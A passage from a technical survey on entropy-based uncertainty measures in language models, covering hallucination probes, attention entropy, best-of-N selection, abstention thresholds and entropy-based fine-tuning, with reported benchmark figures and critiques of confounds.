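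Classifiers of this kind have an advantage over entropy because they learn from labelled answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared them with the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to their answers. The classifiers were more accurate, largely because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. Cases where the classifier was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three question sets. GPT2-XL did better than the classifier on two sets when it was itself trained on right answers, so at least part of the classifier's advantage came from the labels.

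More recent classifiers don't always beat asking the model how confident it is. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) converted the hidden states at every layer into a distribution over tokens, then gave a classifier the entropy of each distribution along with other features. On TriviaQA, the classifier predicted correctness with 78% accuracy for Llama 2 13B, compared with 60% for the model's stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B, the classifier scored 78% and stated confidence scored 79%. Accuracy also overstates how well both methods work when a model is usually right. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier scored 77%, but always predicting "right" would have scored 74%.

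The largest reported advantage for hidden states comes from *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.60 for P(True) and 0.56 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. But a score that used only the answer texts reached 0.77 in the main results, although the paper reports elsewhere that such a score is at chance on this set. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on differences in the text.

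### Clues in the question

A classifier can predict errors without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and 100 open questions with 40% accuracy. A classifier that detects only the type of question has an AUROC of 0.77 on the full set, but 0.5, which is chance, on the open questions alone.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that existing methods rely heavily on clues in the question, such as its subject. They estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question alone and subtract it. Their method has the model answer in one word and uses the model's confidence in that word, much like the first-token score described earlier. Methods that relied on the model's confidence generalized better to new kinds of questions,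 although the one-word method works less well for long answers.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents or data. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its texts based on structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that flagged every text based on structured data and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's method. Classifiers trained on RAGTruth performed close to chance on questions from SQuAD.

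*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better results on RAGTruth with classifiers that use a separate open model to read the text, so the method also works on text from closed models. Its AUROC was 0.89 with all tasks pooled and 0.86 when averaged over the tasks. The pooled figure is higher because a classifier can improve it by recognising the type of task. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report AUROCs near 0.5 for most methods on RAGTruth, but they used only 500 texts and a test set of about 100. Each classifier in *Grounding Probes* is tied to one reading model, layer and numerical precision, so replacing the reading model means retraining the classifier.

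### Changing one thing at a time

A new dataset usually changes the subject, style and difficulty of the questions all at once. Mishra and colleagues separated some of these changes for a linear classifier trained on textbook-style medical questions, which had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on similar questions:

| What changed | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, such as clinical notes or casual language | 0.10 |
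| Dataset, to medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA, an Indian medical entrance exam | 0.21 |

Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the style of the training set barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the low AUROC comes from the way the exam's wrong answers were written. When the style changed, P(True)'s performance fell less than the classifier's, at least for the two larger models. Simhi and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on errors from one kind of prompt worked on other kinds, so changing the wording seems to hurt performance less than changing the dataset.

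Thresholds were less stable than rankings. For one model, the best threshold for the medical classifier ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled examples, reduced the mean calibration error of the raw outputs from 0.34 to 0.14. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.23, probably because there were too few examples.

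### The entropy of attention

Entropy can also be measured on the attention weights inside a model. At each token, every attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far, which determine how much information the head takes from each one. A head's weights add up to one, so they have an entropy, which is low when most of the weight is on a few tokens.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, use 2-Rényi entropy, $-\log \sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. Four equal weights give 1.39 nats, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.20. For each attention head, they average this entropy over the tokens of an answer, then train a logistic regression on the averages. Higher entropy raises the predicted probability of a correct answer for some heads and lowers it for others, so low attention entropy alone isn't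 a sign of truth.

The team tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on trivia, questions that require combining several passages, and medical exams. The mean AUROC was 0.88 on the type of question used in training and 0.76 on the other two. A method based on where attention falls, rather than how widely it spreads, dropped from 0.86 to 0.70. On question types not used in training, the AUROC was about 0.80 for the Qwen3 models and 0.68 for the Llama models.

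*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that attention entropy at the first layer detected wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.94 when the prompt included a passage of evidence. The result did not hold for questions without such a passage. It also comes from the HaluEval dataset, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.98 by comparing the texts of right and wrong answers, without using a model's internal states.

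In one of Ostmeier and colleagues' comparisons, on MedMCQA with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, plain token entropy did better than a classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.56) but worse than attention entropy (0.72). Of the 16 figures the paper gives for the 8-billion-parameter model, 15 are identical to those for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one set is probably a copying error.

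## How can entropy be used to choose what a model says?

If a system chooses between two finished statements by keeping the one with the lower average token entropy, the entropy at the word where they first differ can't help it pick the true one. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are identical up to the name of the city, so the model computes the same distribution at that point for both. If it gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05, the entropy there is 0.75 nats in both texts. Only the surprisals differ at that point, at 0.36 nats for Canberra and 1.39 for Sydney.

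Any difference in mean entropy must come from the tokens after the city, where entropy measures how predictable the rest of the text is. If the model gives high probability to a remark about the opera house after "Sydney" but spreads its probability over many continuations after "Canberra", the false statement can have the lower mean entropy.

Surprisal helps to pick out true statements. The FACTOR benchmark gives a passage with one true continuation and three false ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) scored the continuations by log-probability and chose correctly in 59% of the Wikipedia cases with LLaMA 7B and 71% with LLaMA 65B. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) got only 37% using the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B. Pythia is a weaker model, and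 the paper fed the perplexity into a trained classifier instead of choosing the continuation with the lowest value, which may also have reduced accuracy.

### The entropy of a verdict

Another approach is to ask the model whether each statement is true or false. As with the yes-or-no medical questions, the entropy of the answer doesn't show which answer the model favors. If the model gives "true" a probability of 80% for Canberra and 5% for Sydney, the entropies are 0.50 and 0.20, so a rule that prefers low entropy picks Sydney, even though the model gives "false" a probability of 95% for it.

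The probability of "true" avoids this problem, but small models may judge their own answers badly. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority? (2026)* collected 16 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each question in a large multiple-choice test, and found that this probability had an AUROC of 0.47. The quarter of answers with the highest probabilities were right 32% of the time, compared with 35% for all answers.

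A sounder method is to ask the model the question that the statement answers, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and measure the probability of the stated answer. If 14 of 20 sampled answers are Canberra and five are Sydney, the statement naming Canberra scores 0.70 and the one naming Sydney scores 0.25. The lower the entropy over all the answers, the more the choice can be trusted. A longer text first has to be split into claims and questions, as described earlier. The method still fails if the model has learned a misconception.

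### Ranking several answers to one question

A system can also sample several answers to a question and use entropy to choose which one to return. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning (2025)*, a simple baseline returns the answer with the lowest overall token entropy. The usual alternative is majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and so estimates which answer has the highest probability under the model.

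Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a different score, which measures how far the model's distributions are from uniform:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{p_{ij}} - \log V\right)$$

Here $S$ is the self-certainty, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero if every distribution is uniform, and higher scores mean more certainty. Entropy weights each token by its probability, but self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. A vocabulary of four tokens shows the difference:

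| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, and 0.033 for each of the others | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

In the second row, the model is almost evenly split between two tokens, but its self-certainty is much higher because it gives the other two almost no probability.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems and one set that asks for the output of a program. Average accuracy was 47.9% when they took the first usable answer, 52.7% when they chose by self-certainty and 56.2% when they used majority vote. They also combined the two methods by ranking the $N$ answers by self-certainty and giving the answer ranked $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$. With $p=0$ this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked answer always wins. The best setting reached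 56.5%, slightly above majority vote.

On one of the maths sets, self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while entropy and the other scores levelled off or got worse after 16. Those other scores also favoured longer answers, consistent with the earlier padding example. Perplexity often favoured responses that contained no answer, for instance because the model had started repeating itself.

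### Easy questions and right answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, explain why a score with a good AUROC can be bad at choosing between answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine right on the first and one on the second. Every answer to the first question scores 1, and every answer to the second scores 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because the score only separates the easier question from the harder one.

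The team measured both abilities with five models, including two from the Qwen3 family and two from the Gemma 4 family, on competition maths and graduate-level science. To compare questions, they estimated the chance that the question the model answered correctly more often also had the better average score. In both columns, 0.5 is chance:

| Score, averaged over the whole response | Right or wrong answer to the same question | Easier or harder question |
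|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Highest token probability (log) | 0.528 | 0.659 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |

For entropy, the figure for answers to the same question was between 0.48 and 0.51 for four of the models and 0.67 for the smaller Gemma. Many of the AUROCs reported so far come from studies that score one answer per question. Those AUROCs only compare answers to different questions, so they can't show whether entropy would pick the right answer from several samples.

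Average certainty also depends on the kind of text. In all five models, Zhou and colleagues found higher certainty for punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than for ordinary words, and for the later pieces of a word than for its first piece. An answer can therefore get a higher average just by containing more formulas.

The model's certainty near the end of a response was the best indicator of whether the answer was right, while its certainty over the first 1,000 tokens already gave most of the information about difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used both in a voting system that samples more answers when the openings look uncertain, then gives more weight to votes from responses with confident endings. They measured certainty as the gap between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth. The system's accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses,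 and its main benefit was that it generated only 18% as many tokens.

### When majority vote fails

Majority vote is less accurate than a single sample when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the wrong answer.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting over 64 sampled answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a smaller number of questions gained a lot.

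Entropy didn't help to decide when to vote. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, so the token that gave the answer had almost no effect on the mean entropy. Bahuguna then measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the next best one at that token alone. Even when a response disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. By that point the model's working had already settled the answer. Among responses to the same question, the gap didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

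There is less evidence on choosing among factual answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence (2026)* sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and compared majority vote with a probe on the model's hidden states:

| Question set | Majority vote | Answer with the highest probe score | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| EntityQ | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
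| NQ-Open | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |

The samples often contain a right answer that neither method picks. On NQ-Open, a perfect selector would gain 20 points over majority vote.

### Where the uncertainty occurs

High entropy early in a long solution may mean that the model is considering different approaches, while high entropy near the end suggests that it hasn't settled on an answer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, use this idea to choose between responses. They mark "high entropy phases", which start at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% for that response and end after two consecutive tokens below a lower threshold. If phase $n$ has $m_n$ tokens and its midpoint is at position $p_n$ in a response of $L$ tokens, the entropy centroid is

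$$C = \frac{\sum_n m_n p_n}{L \sum_n m_n}$$

Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a 40-token phase centred on token 200 and a 10-token phase centred on token 800. Its centroid is 0.32. If the two phases swap positions, the centroid is 0.68, although the mean entropy could be the same. After removing outliers, the method returns the response with the lowest centroid.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, covering maths, logic, code and customer-service agents, the centroid method was on average 5.3 points more accurate than a single sample. In the 15 combinations where majority vote was also possible, the centroid method was more accurate in seven, equally accurate in two and less accurate in six. Its main advantage is that it also works for programs and agent tasks, whose outputs can't easily be counted as votes. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability (2026)*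 also finds that the way entropy changes over a chain of reasoning matters more than its size. Neither result shows that the method would pick out true factual statements, which may involve no exploration.

### Choosing token by token

A system can also use entropy to guide the model as it writes. Token entropy can't be used to choose the next token, just as it couldn't be used to choose between Canberra and Sydney, because all the candidates belong to one distribution and so share one entropy. Some methods therefore use the model's internal states to compute a separate entropy for each candidate.

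Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, look at how a candidate's probability develops through the model's layers. They observed that the probabilities of names, dates and similar tokens often rise sharply in the upper layers, while those of routine words change little. Their method, END, works as follows:

1. It converts the hidden states at a range of layers into probabilities, as if each layer were the last.
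2. For each candidate token $v$, it divides the probability at each layer, $P_l(v)$, by the sum over those layers. This gives shares $q_l(v)$ that add up to one.
3. It computes the cross-layer entropy, $E(v) = -\sum_l q_l(v) \log q_l(v)$, which is low if most of the total comes from a few layers.
4. It multiplies the candidate's final probability by $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

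To save time and avoid promoting very unlikely tokens, END adjusts only candidates whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. (The paper's formula for cross-layer entropy lacks the minus sign, but the method needs it.)

Suppose a model slightly prefers Sydney as the capital of Australia, and END uses four layers with $\lambda = 1$:

| Candidate | Probability at each layer | Cross-layer entropy | Adjusted score |
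|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.088 |
| Canberra | 0.01, 0.01, 0.08, 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.146 |

Canberra now ranks first because its probability rose in the later layers, but a wrong name's probability can rise there too. In the paper's example, where the model goes on to write "Sun Yat-sen", the probabilities of other surnames such as Li, Ma and Chen also rose sharply. Cross-layer entropy may therefore be better at distinguishing names from routine words than right names from wrong ones.

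The results fit this reading. With Llama 2 7B chat, the share of exactly matching answers rose from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The gains were large only when the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, where "I have no comment" fell from 20% of responses to 6%.

*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly the hidden state at each word of the prompt points to a candidate next word, then computes the entropy of those strengths across the prompt. For example, when a question mentions hyposmia, the hidden state at that word points strongly to "smell", so "smell" has low entropy and the method raises its probability. The method raised exact-match scores on TriviaQA by 0.9 to 2.0 points for three Llama 2 chat models.

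Das and colleagues favour tokens whose probability is higher at the end of the model than at a lower layer. They first use linear regression to extrapolate the top tokens' probabilities from the later layers to about five layers beyond the real last layer. They use entropy to choose the lower layer, but in opposite ways depending on the benchmark, taking the layer with the lowest entropy for TruthfulQA and the one with the highest entropy for other benchmarks.

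On TruthfulQA, judge models rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table shows percentages before and after each method:

| Method and model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| END, Llama 2 7B chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 80.5 → 94.1 | 39.4 → 61.2 |
| END, Qwen2 7B | 73.6 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 88.9 | 40.8 → 62.1 |
| In-context sharpness, Llama 2 7B chat | 62.9 → 63.2 | 92.8 → 95.8 | 55.8 → 59.1 |
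| In-context sharpness, Llama 2 70B chat | 68.8 → 65.7 | 78.3 → 90.0 | 47.1 → 55.7 |
| Extrapolation, LLaMA 7B | 30.4 → 44.2 | 96.3 → 97.1 | 26.9 → 42.2 |
| Extrapolation, LLaMA 33B | 62.5 → 57.3 | 69.0 → 91.2 | 31.7 → 50.3 |

In half of the rows, the share of true answers fell while the share of informative ones rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method made some uninformative answers informative but also introduced errors. One of END's answers shows this risk. When asked what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River, the original model replied that it had no comment. With END, it answered that the carp would probably die from a drop in water pressure. This answer looks invented, but Wu and colleagues present it as a success.

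The figures aren't comparable between papers. Before any intervention, Llama 2 7B chat scored 39.4% for "both" in one paper and 55.8% in another, a gap bigger than most of the improvements in the table. Wu and colleagues had to use a different judge model because OpenAI had withdrawn the older one, which may explain much of the gap.

### Comparing a model with an infinitely large one

REAL sampling tries to tell whether a model's entropy is high because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are acceptable, which entropy alone can't show. Chang and colleagues observed that larger models in the Pythia family have lower entropy on average. They fit a curve to the entropies of models of different sizes and extend it to estimate the entropy of an infinitely large model. The real model is probably missing knowledge if its entropy is much higher than this estimate, while many continuations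 are probably acceptable if the two are close.

A small model with 70 million parameters learns to predict these curves from the text so far. The difference between its predictions for the real model and for the infinitely large one, called the residual entropy $d$, then controls top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to about $p$:

$$p = e^{-d/T}$$

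The setting $T$ controls how strictly the method limits the model's choices. Suppose $T$ is 2 and the model's entropy is 2.0 nats in two places. Before a screenwriter's name, the estimated limit is 0.2, so $d$ is 1.8 and $p$ is 0.41. At the start of a sentence, the limit is 1.9, so $d$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.95. The method therefore restricts the model to its top choices for the name but lets it begin the sentence in many ways.

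With Pythia 6.9B, REAL sampling balanced factuality and variety better than ordinary top-p sampling. People who compared continuations of 100 prompts judged REAL's more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but they preferred REAL's continuations overall significantly more often. When REAL was combined with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that get a much higher probability from a large model than from a small one, people judged its continuations more factual significantly more often than top-p's (35.5% against 21.5%). Setting $p$ from the model's own measured entropy worked much worse than using the small model's predictions. The method relies on the assumption that bigger models approach the truth, so it doesn't protect against a misconception that every model in the family shares.

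### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when entropy is above a threshold. Entropy is better suited to this than to choosing among samples, because declining depends on telling easy questions from hard ones. The right threshold depends on how harmful errors are. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining earns nothing, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. To apply that rule, it must first convert entropy into a probability of being right.

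The earlier filter, with an AUROC of 0.70, is worth using only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2 times the points a right one gains. It kept 584 of 730 right answers and 146 of 270 wrong ones. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a withheld answer scores zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, filtering lowers the total from 460 to 438. If a wrong answer loses three, filtering raises the total from −80 to 146.

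Counting only false statements leaves out the informative answers a system loses when it declines to answer. On TruthfulQA, a model can get a perfect score for truth by never answering. In tests by Das and colleagues, contrastive decoding raised LLaMA 33B's share of true answers from 62.5% to 81.5% but lowered its share of informative answers from 69% to 45%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 31.7% to 36.7%.

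### Short, common and vague statements

Preferring low entropy can also make the system's answers less informative when it does answer. Selecting for a low sum of token entropies favours short answers, while selecting for a low mean can favour long ones.

Restricting a model to its most probable tokens also favours common statements. When asked to name a French city, the model will output Paris more often and Limoges less often, although both are correct. Chang and colleagues found a trade-off between factuality and variety in all 13 existing sampling methods they tested.

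Choosing statements with low entropy favors vague ones, because they are true in more cases. Suppose a model gives someone's birthplace as Leeds with probability 0.4, York 0.3, Hull 0.2 and Paris 0.1. The entropy over cities is 1.28 nats. Over countries it is only 0.33, because England has a probability of 0.9, and over continents it is zero, because all four cities are in Europe. "She was born in England" is safer than naming a city, but it may be useless to someone who needs the city. A system can limit this bias toward vagueness by asking "In which city was she born?" and comparing only answers that name a city.

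## What happens when a model is trained to prefer its own low-entropy outputs?

Selecting among outputs leaves the model unchanged, so a system has to sample and score outputs again for every question. Developers can instead train the model to prefer low-entropy outputs, in one of two ways. With fixed preferences, they sample and score a set of outputs once, then train the model to favour those with low entropy. With a continuous reward, they score new outputs throughout training and reinforce those with the lowest entropy. A continuous reward adds the risk that the model will drift into text that has low entropy without being more factual, such as endless repetition.

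Researchers have properly tested fixed preferences on factual statements, but most tests of continuous rewards use maths and code. Results from maths may not carry over to facts, because a model can often solve a maths problem by reasoning better, but it cannot work out a person's birthday that it never learned.

### Training on preferences scored once

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ran the first full test, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters to write biographies and answer medical questions. They built the preferences as follows:

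1. They sampled ten short biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and turned each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. A Llama model answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the equivalent answers.
4. Each claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and each response's score was the average over its claims.
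5. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the preferred one.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320 pairs, minus any ties.

The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. The gain of a response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the amount by which training has raised its log-probability:

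$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats and lowers the other by 5. The loss falls to 0.31. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

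A claim's score is the share of answers that fall in the largest group, whether or not the claim itself belongs to that group. If 18 of 20 answers say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, a biography that says Paris and one that says Lyon both get 0.90 for that claim. Because the score depends on the question and not on the answer the biography gives, training on it should mainly teach the model which facts to mention, and only indirectly which answers to give.

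### Fewer facts, and far fewer wrong ones

Before DPO, Tian and colleagues trained each model to imitate all the sampled responses, good and bad. The table compares each model after this step with the same model after DPO. An automatic checker counted how many claims in each response agreed with Wikipedia and how many disagreed.

| Model and task | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
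| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 | 56.8% → 78.3% |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 | 63.0% → 64.2% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 70.1% → 84.6% |
| Llama-2, medical answers | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 | 63.5% → 70.4% |

After training, Llama-1's biographies contained 76% fewer wrong facts and 23% fewer correct ones. Under the same normal assumption as before, a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.85 to match this, although a trained model can also replace facts rather than only drop them. These biographies are the best evidence that a preference for consistent answers can make a model's statements more accurate, but Llama-1's medical answers barely improved.

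The paper describes sampling both the responses and the repeated answers from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was trained on preferences based on the older model's uncertainty. The Llama-2 rows therefore don't quite test training a model to prefer outputs it is certain about itself. Llama-2 improved on the medical questions and Llama-1 didn't, so the preferences must have contained some useful information.

The team also built preferences by checking each claim against Wikipedia. Training on these preferences raised the share of correct facts in Llama-1's biographies to 81.2% and the number of correct facts from 13.8 to 14.8. Checking against an outside source can reward a true claim that the model is unsure of, which consistency can't do. Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement for the Llama-1 version trained on these preferences, but they didn't check the version trained on consistency.

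Both kinds of training also changed the style. The sentences became simpler and less conversational, and some biographies no longer told events in order.

### Entropy or the largest group?

The main experiments used the share of the largest group, and a smaller comparison used entropy over the groups instead. The two scores always give the same ranking when there are two groups, but they can differ when there are more. For example, groups of 6, 3 and 1 have a bigger largest share than groups of 5 and 5 (0.6 against 0.5), but also a higher entropy (0.90 nats against 0.69).

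The comparison used 12 answers per question. It also varied what the model had to answer again (a full question or just a name or noun phrase) and how the program matched answers. These are the shares of correct facts after training:

| Method | Biographies, entropy | Biographies, largest group | Medical, entropy | Medical, largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or noun phrases, matched by words | 69.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
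| Questions, matched by words | 81.0% | 84.0% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| Questions, matched by GPT-3.5 | 77.8% | 79.4% | 66.1% | 66.8% |

The largest-group score did slightly better than entropy in four of the six comparisons, tied in one, and did worse in one, on medical questions. Turning claims into questions mattered much more for the biographies, where it raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points. Oddly, simple word matching beat GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching is wrong by a consistent amount, which does little harm when ranking pairs, while GPT-3.5's errors are less predictable.

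### Training for informative answers

If training favours facts that a model is sure of, it may also favour vague ones, like "She was born in England". In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) address vagueness directly, but with labelled answers instead of entropy. Each of their 3,000 training questions has a hierarchy of correct answers, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level $j$ earns $1/\sqrt{j}$, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. They turn these rewards into preferences and train with DPO.

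Suppose the city of someone's birth is at level 1 and the country at level 2. If the model is certain of the country, naming it gets a reward of 0.71. Naming the city gets $2p - 1$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of being right. The reward therefore favors the vaguer answer only when $p$ is below about 0.85.

*InFact* uses semantic entropy as a rival method. The untrained model answers only if more than half of its samples fall into one group. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where precision is the share of attempted answers that are right and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly:

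| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | 53.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Semantic entropy filter | 64.5% | 45.8% | 55.5% | 31.4% |
| *InFact* training | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% | 35.9% |

Training on labels did better on both measures, though the trained models gave fewer correct answers than the original model. It may also have taught the models to treat longer answers as more informative. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's.

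### Rewarding low entropy continuously

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use entropy itself as the reward. Their method, RENT, gives each response the negative of its mean token entropy:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$. No correct answers are needed. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

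If three responses have mean entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their rewards after this conversion are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Entropies of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would give the same rewards, so the pressure to lower entropy doesn't fade by itself as the model becomes more certain. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which counteracts this pressure.

Models can lose marks on these tests just by putting the answer in the wrong format, so the team also trained versions with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table shows accuracy for two of the six models:

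| Test | Mistral-7B, before | Format reward | Entropy reward | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 38.1% | 39.3% | 49.2% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.2% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
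| GPQA (science) | 17.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. But for every test except GSM8K, the models had trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which had separate test questions, only Mistral did much better with the entropy reward than with the format reward. The other five models scored between 0.7 percentage points lower and 1.0 higher.

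Training Qwen2.5-7B with the entropy reward raised its average accuracy over the five tests from 50.2% to 57.7%, but rewards assigned by coin flip also raised it, to 52.8%. About a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues also warn that overconfidence can make their method "fail catastrophically".

### One prompt and ten steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, minimise mean token entropy directly as a loss instead of using a reward. This loss sharpens the distribution at every position in the text the model has just written, whereas a reward makes whole responses more or less likely.

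Gao and colleagues used entropy minimisation to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a single maths problem about wind pressure. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six maths, logic and coding tests rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. One problem can't have taught the model that much maths, so the training must have brought out abilities it already had. The researchers reach the same conclusion and call entropy minimisation a tool for shaping distributions rather than a way of learning.

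The result is fragile. Average scores on the maths tests peaked around step 10 and then fell, even as the loss kept falling. Changing only the random seed could change the average score by a factor of two. The team reports results from a training temperature of 0.5 partly because scores varied more there and so could peak higher, which means the reported scores reflect some luck.

The method also needs labels to choose its "unlabelled" problem. The team looks for problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and checking that requires the answers. (The wind problem's listed answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct figure is 12.7, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been a matter of rounding.)

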